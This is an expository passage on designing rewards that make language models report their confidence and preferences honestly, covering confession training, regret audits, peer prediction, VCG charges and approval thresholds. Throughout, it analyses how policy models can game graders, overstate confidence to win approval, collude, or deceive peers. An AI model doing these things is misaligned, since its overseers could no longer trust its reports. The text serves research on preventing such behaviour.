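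Many reward models return a score instead of pass or fail. If developers use that score v, between 0 and 1, in place of the verdict, the reward becomes v − (c − v)², and the policy model can gain by giving a more predictable answer with a lower expected score. Its best report c is the average score it expects, and its expected reward is then that average minus the variance of the score. An answer with a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0 earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while a vague answer that is certain to score 0.5 earns 0.5.

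The developers can fix this by randomly treating the answer as a pass with probability v and as a fail otherwise. The expected reward is then the square of the average score, or 0.36 for the first answer and 0.25 for the vague one. So the policy model again does best by choosing the answer with the highest average score.

### Rewarding the self-report separately

A self-report can cover more than one number. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, and admitting a violation does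 not lower that reward.

The researchers tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as exploiting a flawed test or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. According to OpenAI, almost all of these failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

Separating the rewards removes one reason to lie, because under a single reward, admitting a violation could cancel out what the model gained from it. But separation does not ensure that honesty earns the highest confession reward. The grader often cannot verify whether the model followed an instruction, so it scores how complete and well supported the account is. OpenAI argues that a true account is usually easier to produce than a false one the grader would accept. That could stop being true as models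 get better at inventing consistent stories, whereas the two conditions for truthfulness do not depend on the agent's skill at lying.

One experiment tested this by using a deliberately weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The policy model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, which scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. Honesty was apparently the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even from a grader that the model could exploit in its main answers. The experiments used relatively little computation, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

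Even with separate rewards, training on confessions changes the same parameters that produce the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model answers.

### Training a network to have low regret

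Auction designers faced the problem of learned payment rules before language model developers did. No one has a general formula for the auction that maximises revenue when several bidders compete for several items, so researchers train neural networks to find good auctions. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) introduced RegretNet, which uses one network to allocate the items and another to set the payments. Nothing in either network forces the auction to be truthful, so training maximises revenue subject to the constraint that each bidder's average regret is zero.

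For a given set of values, a bidder's regret is

(highest utility from any bid, holding the other bids fixed) − (utility from bidding truthfully).

The training procedure estimates regret by drawing sample values for all the bidders and searching for each bidder's most profitable lie. It then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and make those lies less profitable, and repeats the search. For two bidders and three items, this took about nine hours. An older method took 69 hours, considered only five possible values per item, and produced an auction with higher regret.

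Low measured regret does not guarantee truthfulness, for two reasons. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) explains that RegretNet looks for the best lie by gradient descent, which improves a false bid in small steps. If the search misses a better lie, the measured regret is too low. The measured regret is also an average, so a value of 0.001 could mean a regret of 0.1 in one case in a hundred and none in the rest.

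Dütting and colleagues prove that average regret on a large enough sample is close to average regret on new cases from the same distribution. But training changes the distribution of a policy model's responses by moving them towards whatever earns the most reward. Exact checks are possible for small networks but slow. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) tolerates a regret of 0.0001 in its own version of RegretNet, and reports that an exact optimisation method takes 21 to 100 minutes to verify ten auctions. Such methods are far from able to check a reward model that has billions of parameters and reads free text.

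### Truthful by construction

Other networks are truthful whatever values their parameters take. RochetNet, also from Dütting and colleagues, learns a menu of bundles and prices for a single bidder, who gets the entry that is best according to its report. The bidder's report never changes the menu, although training does, so both conditions hold exactly throughout training.

Several bidders are harder to handle than one because two of them may choose the same item. Cutting back everyone's share of an item in excess demand would ruin truthfulness. A bidder's report affects the others' menus, and so their choices, which means the bidder could change its own share by misreporting. In *GemNet*, Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) train a network that builds each bidder's menu from the other bids, and penalise it for menus that lead to conflicts. After training, they raise some prices just enough to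 rule out the remaining conflicts, with a safety margin that covers every possible set of values. The resulting auctions are exactly truthful. They earned slightly less than RegretNet's auctions, which are only approximately truthful, but more than auctions from earlier methods that guarantee exact truthfulness.

Self-assessment is the easier case, because the policy model is the only agent and its choice cannot conflict with anyone else's. A menu for confidence consists of pairs of rewards, one if the answer passes and one if it fails. Suppose training has produced three pairs:

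| Menu item | Reward for a pass | Reward for a fail | Selected if c is | Expected reward at a 60% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | below 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.2 | between 0.25 and 0.67 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.8 | above 0.67 | 0.22 |

The formula selects the item with the highest expected reward at the stated confidence. A policy model with a 60% chance of passing gets item B if it reports honestly. If it states 90%, its expected reward is 0.06 lower. No item gives more reward for a fail than for a pass, so the model has no reason to fail on purpose. All reports between 25% and 67% earn the same reward, but a longer menu would narrow such ranges.

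A smooth version learns the weights on the abstention thresholds. Any nonnegative weighting with a finite total keeps the reward proper and safe from deliberate failure, so developers could train a network to output the weights and keep them positive, for example by taking exponentials. Learning errors would then strengthen or weaken the incentives for honesty at particular confidence levels, but would not reverse them.

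Tan and colleagues give two families of rewards that show how this could work with a single adjustable number, k. In one family, the weight on a bet at price t is proportional to 1/(1 + kt), so overstating reduces the reward less than understating by the same amount. In the other, the weight is proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − t)), so overstating reduces it more. They set k by hand, at values such as 1 and 4, but a training procedure could choose it to suit the mistakes a particular policy model makes. The weights may depend on the question, because the policy model doesn't write the question. If they depended on the answer, the model could gain by choosing an answer whose weights give higher rewards.

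All of these designs still need a grader to judge the answer. They guarantee honest reports about whether the answer will pass, but these are honest reports about whether it is right only if the grader is accurate.

### A regret audit

If a reward model already reads the whole response, including its stated confidence, its developer can measure how much the policy model would gain by misreporting. This measurement requires a set of questions with known answers.

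1. Collect answers from the policy model and mark each one right or wrong with the answer key.
2. Make eleven copies of each answer that differ only in the stated confidence: 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%.
3. Score every copy with the complete reward used in training. Let R₁(c) be the average reward for right answers at stated confidence c, and R₀(c) the average for wrong ones.
4. For each belief p on the same scale, compute the expected reward of every possible report, U(c, p) = p·R₁(c) + (1 − p)·R₀(c).
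5. The regret of honesty at p is the highest value of U(c, p) over all c, minus U(p, p).

The developer does not need to know what the policy model believes, because the calculation covers every belief. For the swayed grader in the earlier example, the audit would find R₁(c) = 1.8c − c² and R₀(c) = 0. A perfect grader would give R₀(c) = −c², so the flat curve shows that overconfidence in wrong answers is not penalized. Step 5 would then give the regrets in the last column of the earlier table, which peak at 0.108 when p = 0.3.

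In step 3, the developer has to average before searching for the best report. RegretNet can search case by case because a bidder knows its own value, but a policy model reports its confidence without information on whether its answer is right. If the developer picked the best confidence for each answer separately, under an accurate RLCR reward it would be 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones. At p = 0.7, the audit would then measure a regret of 0.21, even though truthful reporting is optimal under that reward.

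A single pair of curves can also mislead if the grader treats easy and hard questions differently. Wrong answers to hard questions may be more likely to pass, and the policy model's beliefs also tend to be low on those questions. The developer should repeat the calculation for groups of questions of similar difficulty. In small groups, the highest of the eleven averages will tend to be too high because of noise. Using half of the answers to choose the best report and the other half to measure its advantage removes this bias.

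The same method can test whether wording affects the reward. The developer keeps the answer and the number fixed and has another model rewrite the text in plain, hedged and assertive styles. After checking that the rewrites have not changed the content, the developer compares the average reward for each style, separately for right and wrong answers. If assertive wording raises the reward for wrong answers, the grader is rewarding overconfidence, even if it handles the number correctly.

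The developer can judge whether a regret is large by comparing it with the reward for better answers. Under an accurate RLCR reward, an honest model gains 0.054 by raising its chance of being right from 60% to about 64%. A regret of 0.054 therefore means that exaggerating increases the reward as much as a four-point improvement in accuracy does, and it is probably much easier to learn.

The audit covers only the misreports that the developer includes, so the regret it measures is a lower limit. A short training run against the reward model, as in the experiment by Leng and colleagues, is a useful further test because it can find reward-raising wording that the developer did not think of. If the policy model's stated confidence rises during the run but its accuracy does not, the developer can add the new wording to the audit and measure the regret again.

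## What can be guaranteed when there is no answer key?

Every reward described so far needs a grader to decide whether an answer is right. Sometimes no grader can, because the question is too hard for any available person or program, or because it is a matter of taste. Developers then have only the reports to work with. If the reports are models' judgments of answers, developers can score each report against the others. If they are preferences stated by people or firms, developers can charge those people or firms for their influence on the result.

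### Paying a report for what it predicts

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards each participant according to how their report relates to the others' reports. Rewarding simple agreement doesn't work, because anyone who expects to be in the minority gains by lying.

Suppose models A and B separately judge whether answers to a set of similar questions are right. Both judge the answer right in 68% of cases and wrong in 8%. Only A judges it right in 12%, and only B does in the other 12%. When A judges an answer wrong, B therefore judges it right 60% of the time (0.12 out of 0.20). If A is rewarded for matching B's judgment, it should report "right" even when it judges the answer wrong.

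Peer prediction rewards A for improving a forecast of B's report:

1. Before A reports, the forecast gives an 80% chance that B will say "right".
2. If A says "right", the forecast rises to 85%. If A says "wrong", it falls to 60%.
3. B reports. A receives the logarithm of the new probability of B's actual report divided by the old one.

| A's report | Reward if B says "right" | Reward if B says "wrong" | Average if A thinks "right" | Average if A thinks "wrong" |
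|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.061 | ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.288 | 0.008 | −0.079 |
| "Wrong" | ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.288 | ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.693 | −0.141 | 0.105 |

Honest reporting now gives A the higher expected score in both cases. A's report in effect selects a forecast of what B will say, and because the logarithmic score is proper, A does best on average with the forecast that matches its own belief. When A thinks an answer is wrong, it still expects B to disagree, but saying "wrong" scores higher on average because it doubles the forecast probability of B also saying "wrong", which is rare.

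An honest A earns 0.028 on average. This figure is the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

*The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* corrects plain agreement more simply. It divides the payment for agreeing on an answer by the square root of how often two participants agree on that answer. In the example, agreeing on "right" pays 1/√0.68 = 1.21 and agreeing on "wrong" pays 1/√0.08 = 3.54. If A thinks an answer is wrong, it expects 0.4 × 3.54 = 1.41 from saying "wrong" and 0.6 × 1.21 = 0.73 from lying and saying "right".

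### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the method to free text. Several participant models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the log-probability of one participant's whole answer, first without seeing a second participant's answer and then after seeing it. The second participant receives the difference as its reward. The procedure repeats this for every pair and adds up each participant's rewards.

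In the paper's illustration, three participants answer a question about when a rule of legal evidence does not apply. After the expert sees Eve's answer, the log-probability it assigns to another participant's answer falls from −309.0 to −325.4, which lowers Eve's score by 16.4. The final scores are −16.7 for Eve, 34.9 for Ruth and 33.8 for Grace.

The incentive theorem assumes that all participants and experts assign the same prior probabilities to every combination of honest answers. Honest answers and honest forecasts then form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can raise its expected score by deviating alone. No other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected score, but some give the same one. For example, expected scores would not change if every participant swapped "right" and "wrong" and the expert knew it, because the reports would be just as informative about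 one another.

The theorem makes truthfulness an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. In the example with A and B, suppose B always says "wrong". A then earns 0.693 by saying "wrong" and loses 0.288 by saying "right", whatever it believes. If both models always say "wrong", each earns 0.693 per question, about 25 times the honest average. The theorem excludes this because in equilibrium the expert's forecasts match how participants behave. An expert that correctly predicted B's behavior would forecast "wrong" with certainty, and A's report would earn ln(1/1) = 0. An expert with fixed forecasts does not prevent this strategy.

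Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. A second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as they all come from the same population and their differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts. If nobody gives any option on a four-option question less than a 1% chance, the theorem's condition requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that lying gains at most 0.1 on average. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover the main experiments, which had two to 16 participants.

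### Training and evaluation results

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues gathered 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy below its original 50.8%. They then used peer prediction to score answers from four copies of the model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers.

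| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after peer-prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

Training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four copies that supplied answers were honest, which favours peer prediction. The experiment also used training pairs fixed in advance, so the model could not search for new answers that would exploit the expert.

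Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could identify deceptive models. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were five to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. They explain that a weak expert relies on one participant's answer to predict another's, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more than that of a strong expert, which can predict the answer unaided.

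The scores were less reliable on individual questions. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant models, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger one. When scores were averaged by subject, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs a partial answer key in practice.

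### What a dominant strategy costs

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, obtains a stronger guarantee by asking participants many similar questions. A mechanism is dominantly truthful in Kong's sense if it meets two requirements:

- Honesty maximises a participant's expected payment whatever strategies the others use.
- If at least one informative peer is honest, honesty pays strictly more than any strategy except a consistent relabelling of the answers, such as always swapping "right" and "wrong".

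The second requirement excludes a flat fee, which gives no reason to lie but none to be honest either.

For two participants and yes-or-no judgments, the mechanism divides the questions into two batches. In each batch it counts the four possible pairs of reports and computes

D = (both "right") × (both "wrong") − (only A "right") × (only B "right").

This is the determinant of the two-by-two table of counts. The payment is D for one batch times D for the other. With more participants, each receives the sum of these payments over all its peers.

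The expected payment is proportional to the square of the same expression computed from probabilities. In the example with A and B, the expression is 0.68 × 0.08 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. If A says "right" half the time when it thinks "wrong", the four probabilities become 0.74, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.06. The expression then falls to 0.02, and the expected payment falls to a quarter of what it was.

In general, A's strategy multiplies the expression by a factor equal to the chance that A says "right" when it thinks "right" minus the chance that A says "right" when it thinks "wrong". This factor is 1 for an honest A, 0 for an A that ignores its judgment, and −1 for an A that always swaps the answers. B's strategy contributes a similar factor, which A cannot change. Because the expression is squared, A does best with a factor of 1 or −1 whatever B does, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

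The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The questions look alike in advance, and the participants' judgments on each are an independent draw from one distribution.
- Each participant uses the same strategy on every question.
- Participants do not communicate, and each report depends only on the participant's own judgment and on chance.
- There are at least twice as many questions as possible answers, so at least four for yes-or-no judgments.
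- Forming a judgment takes no effort.
- Participants care only about their expected payment.

Four questions are enough for the theorem, but the resulting payments are very noisy. In the example, with two questions in each batch, an honest pair receives 0 about 98.1% of the time, 1 about 1.3% of the time and −1 about 0.6% of the time. The average payment is 0.0064 and the standard deviation is more than 20 times as large, so a training algorithm would need many batches to detect the incentive. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how fast this kind of noise falls as the number of questions grows.

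Kong uses the determinant because the usual measure of mutual information contains logarithms. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that this measure cannot be estimated without bias from a fixed number of questions. The determinant is a polynomial in the probabilities, so the two batches give an unbiased estimate of its square.

Language models can easily break the assumption that reports depend only on judgments. Suppose half the questions have an even number of words, and B says "right" for those and "wrong" otherwise. If A's judgments are unrelated to word count, honest reports earn A nothing on average. If A uses the same rule as B, the expression becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the expected payment is 39 times what two honest models would receive. Kong's theorem assumes that models don't use this strategy, and the payment rule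 does not prevent them from using it.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Kong's payment to language models that judge another model's answers. It reports factual accuracy more than 10% higher than existing methods on tests including ARC, MMLU and GPQA. The method adjusts how likely each judge is to give each verdict without retraining the judge, and in the theory those probabilities stay close to a reference that can itself be truthful. The results therefore do not test whether the payment would make a dishonest judge honest. Kong's guarantee also does not cover the model that writes the answers, because that model is rewarded for matching the judges' majority verdict.

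### Shared errors and copies of one model

Even perfectly honest models can agree on a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas correlations between human forecasters usually lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

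Peer prediction rewards shared errors as well as shared knowledge, since both make one report useful for predicting another. The mechanism is still truthful because each model reports what it believes, but developers cannot treat a high score as evidence that an answer is right. Kong also proves that the rewards can rank participants by the quality of their judgments without an answer key. This result also assumes that participants' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, an assumption that the evidence on language models contradicts.

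An equilibrium protects against a participant that deviates alone, but copies of one model share their parameters, so a training update changes all of them together. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples gave. After long training, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. The model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

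Kong's payment would give nothing to copies that gave the same answer to every question. It would still reward copies that all followed a cue such as word count, even without communicating. Using different base models, as Chen and colleagues do, makes this less likely, but the correlated errors suggest that different models also respond to the same cues.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four participants with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems do not cover collusion, which the researchers call an open problem.

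Majority votes can still be useful for training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds that rewards computed from a model's own outputs can improve models with strong earlier training in the subject, such as Qwen models on mathematics and science. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when majority votes can replace verification, focusing on whether the errors in a batch share a component. Errors partly cancel when they push training in different directions, but not when most samples make the same mistake.

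If developers can check even a few answers, they can restore the stronger guarantee for stated confidence. Suppose they check a random 5% of answers after the model has stated its confidence, give 20 times the RLCR reward on those and give no reward on the rest. The average reward is the same as the ordinary RLCR reward, so honesty is best whatever other models report. This method makes the rewards noisier, and it works only if the model can't tell which answers the developers will check. It doesn't help with questions that nobody can ever check.

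### Why exaggerated preferences pay

People's preferences between responses can't have an answer key, even in principle. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share the cost of training one model. Each group submits a reward model that represents its preferences and reports how many members it has. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total reported value, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model.

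Suppose two hospitals of equal size are choosing between detailed and brief replies, and the initial model gives each half the time. The first hospital values a detailed reply at 1 and a brief one at 0.5. The second values them at 0.4 and 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If both hospitals report honestly, the trained model gives detailed replies 47.5% of the time. If the first hospital claims brief replies are worthless to it, the share rises to 59.9%.

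| First hospital's report for brief replies | Detailed replies | True value to first hospital | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 47.5% | 0.738 | 0.031 | 0.707 |
| 0 | 59.9% | 0.799 | 0.123 | 0.676 |

Without a charge, the hospital gains 0.062 by exaggerating. Sun and colleagues prove that, when there is no charge, any group that prefers some responses to others and values every response above zero has a false report that serves it strictly better than the truth, whatever the other groups report.

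The charge in the table extends VCG to include the penalty. The first hospital pays the drop in the second hospital's value net of the penalty, from the maximum possible without the first hospital to the level under the trained model. With honest reports, this net value falls from 0.7443 to 0.7137, so the first hospital pays 0.0306. Exaggerating gains the first hospital 0.062 but raises its charge by 0.093. Under this charge, reporting both preferences and group size honestly is a dominant strategy, and an honest group's utility is never negative.

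Sun and colleagues tested the charge with models built from Llama 2 7B, using pairs of groups with different priorities, such as harmlessness and humour. A group could raise the value it received by overstating its size or reporting more polarised preferences. Once the charge was deducted, honest reporting gave the highest utility in every case tested.

Calculating exact charges takes a lot of compute because the provider has to train an extra model for each group, with that group left out. Reusing checkpoints from the main training run avoids the extra training, but a group's report influences those checkpoints, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but a charge can then become negative, meaning the provider pays the group.

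People often find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on each. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) estimates each participant's costs from such comparisons and uses the estimates to set VCG payments. With high probability, a participant's gain from lying stays below a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound. The proof assumes that costs are linear in known features and that choices follow a standard model of noisy comparisons. The paper applies the method to allocating electricity use among households, not to training language models.

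Quasilinear utility is more plausible for these participants than for a policy model, because hospitals and households have money and can spend it on other things. But Sun and colleagues also assume that one unit of a group's value is worth one unit of payment. If it were worth two units of payment to the first hospital, the hospital would gain 0.124 by exaggerating and pay only 0.093 more, so it would lie.

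### Honest preferences without payments

Many people are paid to supply preference data, and charging them for influence would be impractical. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what is possible without payments. They show that one strategic labeler can ruin the result of an existing method by overstating a preference about a feature nobody actually cares about. In the worst case, the trained policy has almost no value to the group, even though a very good policy was available.

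Strict truthfulness also limits how well a method can perform. With k labelers, any method that makes honesty a dominant strategy achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case, no matter how much data it has. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A truthful method must either follow one fixed labeler, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad for everyone.

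Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by restricting the setting and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each labeler cares about each feature of a response, then takes the median across labelers for each feature. Exaggeration affects the median less than the mean. If five people give a feature weights of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, both the mean and the median are 5. If the last person claims 100 instead, the mean rises to 23.2 but the median stays at 5.

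The estimates contain errors, so the method selects the policy with the highest worst-case value over all plausible medians. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons that labeler makes, provided the comparisons cover the range of possible policies well. With enough labelers, and enough data from each, the trained policy approaches the best one.

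These results require that each labeler's reward be a weighted sum of known features and that the policy be able to set each feature's average level independently of the others. The second condition is hard to meet for text because more thorough replies are usually longer.

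## What if the self-assessment decides what happens next?

Developers usually ask for a stated confidence because they intend to act on it. A coding tool might merge a patch if the policy model reports at least 80% confidence that the patch works, and otherwise send it to an engineer. The case for proper scores depends on the report affecting only the score. If the report also decides what happens to the answer, a proper score may no longer make honesty the best choice.

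### A bonus for being accepted

Suppose the developers accept every answer whose stated confidence c is at least 0.8, and acceptance is worth 0.04 to the policy model on the RLCR scale. The training reward could create this value, for example by giving extra credit for tasks finished without human help. Whether a model would value acceptance for its own sake is a separate question.

Stating c instead of the true belief p lowers the expected RLCR reward by (c − p)². A model with p below 0.8 therefore loses (0.8 − p)² by stating 0.8 and gains the bonus of 0.04. The gain is larger than the loss when p is between 0.6 and 0.8.

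| True belief p | Expected total if honest | Expected total if stating 0.8 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | either |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.9 |

The model's best report is 0.8 whenever its belief is between 0.6 and 0.8, so the developers accept answers that are barely 60% likely to be right. The first of Nisan's two conditions still holds, because each report leads to a fixed decision and fixed rewards. The second fails because the scoring formula leaves out the value of acceptance, so it no longer selects the item the model values most.

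Gradual acceptance doesn't remove the incentive to overstate. If the developers accept an answer with probability c, the expected bonus is 0.04c and the best report is p + 0.02. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do et al., 2026) proves that a strictly proper score stops being proper if developers add any smooth reward that varies with the report. The expected score peaks at the honest report, so a tiny misreport barely lowers it, and even a slight slope in the added reward gives some misreport a higher expected total. For a small bonus, the overstatement is roughly the bonus times the rate at which the chance of acceptance rises with c, divided by the score's weight m(p) on bets at price p. Here that is 0.04 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.02.

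With a sharp threshold, developers don't need an answer key to look for a cluster of reports at exactly 80%. They do need to check some of those answers to confirm that only 70% are right. According to a bound in the same paper, checking about 600 answers is enough to detect a ten-point gap with at most a 5% risk of error in either direction.

### Charging for acceptance

The developers can cancel the bonus by subtracting 0.04 for each accepted answer. A model with p = 0.7 then has an expected reward of 0.48 if it states 0.8 and 0.49 if it states 0.7, so honesty is best again.

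Boutilier (2011) derives this kind of charge for human advisers in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honest forecasts optimal if and only if it equals a proper score minus the forecaster's own value for the mayor's decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold, because the mayor can promise to deduct the right amount for either decision.

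If the value depends on the result, the deduction must depend on it too. Suppose a merged patch earns the model an extra 0.05 if it works and nothing if it fails. The developers should then deduct 0.05 only for merged patches that work.

The charge is hard to set because it has to match the model's value for acceptance. A seller in a second-price auction doesn't need to know beforehand what winning is worth to a bidder, because the bid supplies that information, whereas a stated confidence supplies only p. If the developers created the bonus themselves, they know its size and could drop it. Otherwise they have to estimate it, and even a small error can reward misreporting. If they charge 0.03 for acceptance worth 0.04, a model with a belief between 0.7 and 0.8 still gets a higher expected score by stating 0.8. If they charge 0.05, a model with a belief between 0.8 and 0.9 does best to state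 just under 0.8 and avoid acceptance.

Boutilier's general bounds follow the same pattern. If the decision maker knows each of the expert's values to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, and under a score like RLCR the size of the lie is at most proportional to √δ. The harm to decisions is limited because the expert is tempted to lie only when its belief is near the threshold, where the decision maker is almost indifferent between the options.

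Boutilier's analysis also suggests making the score steeper near the threshold. If the developers raise the RLCR weight from 2 to 32 for confidences between 0.75 and 0.8, a model that believes 0.75 but reports 0.8 lowers its expected score by 0.04. Even without a charge, the model then gains by exaggerating only if its belief is above 0.75. Keeping the threshold secret helps less, because a model with a rough idea of where it lies can still gain by exaggerating.

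### Calibrated autonomy

Developers who cannot penalize acceptance to offset its value to the model can raise the threshold to allow for exaggeration. Suppose acceptance is worth 0.01 and they want only answers with p of at least 0.8. If they set the threshold at 0.9, a model with p = 0.8 breaks even by stating 0.9, and a model with a lower p loses by doing so. The developers then accept exactly the answers they want, but a model with any p between 0.8 and 0.9 reports 0.9.

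Lovén and colleagues prove that this works if acceptance is worth the same for every answer and no more than the squared distance between the target and 1, which here is 0.2² = 0.04. If acceptance is worth more than that, some answers below the target are accepted even with a threshold of 100%.

The trilemma in the paper's title is that no agent can always take the most rewarding action, report its exact chance of success, and receive approval to act alone if its best action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval threshold. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the threshold doesn't win approval. The result about exaggeration is more informative, but it depends on the tools the designer has. Lovén and colleagues allow a proper score and an approval rule but no separate charge for approval, so their theorem doesn't rule out Boutilier's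 remedy.

Their experiment also tested only selection among a model's answers, not training. They drew up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions from Qwen-2.5-7B and computed a confidence for each answer from its token probabilities. They then selected the answer with the highest payoff, which combined calibration with a bonus for clearing a confidence threshold of 0.7. On questions where the model's accuracy was below 70%, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. The payoff clearly favours answers just above the threshold, but the result doesn't show that a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

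The paper's other remedy is to take the confidence from a separate critic that gets no reward from acceptance. If the critic has the same information as the model writing the answer, its best report is the true chance of success. The critic that Wu and colleagues trained to predict correctness could fill this role.

### When nobody checks the rejected answers

Acceptance also affects what the developers find out. They run a merged patch and learn whether it works, but they may never learn whether a rejected patch would have worked. Without that result, they can't compute the RLCR reward for it.

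Suppose an answer is accepted only if the model states a confidence of at least 0.8, and that accepted answers earn the RLCR reward while rejected ones earn zero. If the model believes it is right with probability p, its expected reward for stating 0.8 is 1.6p − 0.64, which is positive for any p above 0.4. A model whose belief is between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore does best to overstate its confidence as 0.8, even if acceptance has no value of its own. If the reward is instead minus the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness (1 or 0), it is never positive, so a model that isn't certain of being right does best to state less than 0.8 and avoid being scored.

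The developers can fix this without checking any rejected answers by dropping all bets at prices below 0.8. A rejected answer then involves no bets and scores zero, while an accepted one scores 2c − c² − 0.96 if right and 0.64 − c² if wrong. An honest model's expected score is zero when p is below 0.8 and (p − 0.8)² when it is above. The developers should also add one sizeable bet at exactly 0.8, since otherwise a model with a lower belief could state 0.8 without lowering its expected score. However, this score gives no information about beliefs below 0.8, and it gives the model no reason to try on questions where it can't expect to reach that level.

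To learn about lower beliefs, they can use the random checks already described for cases without a full answer key, this time only on rejected answers. Suppose they check a tenth of these and multiply the scores by ten. An honest model with p = 0.7 earns 9.1 if they check the answer and it is right, −4.9 if they check it and it is wrong, and 0 if they don't check it. The average is

0.1 × (0.7 × 9.1 − 0.3 × 4.9) = 0.49,

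which is the ordinary RLCR reward. Without the multiplication, honesty would earn only 0.049 on average, and the model would do better to state 0.8 and expect 0.48.

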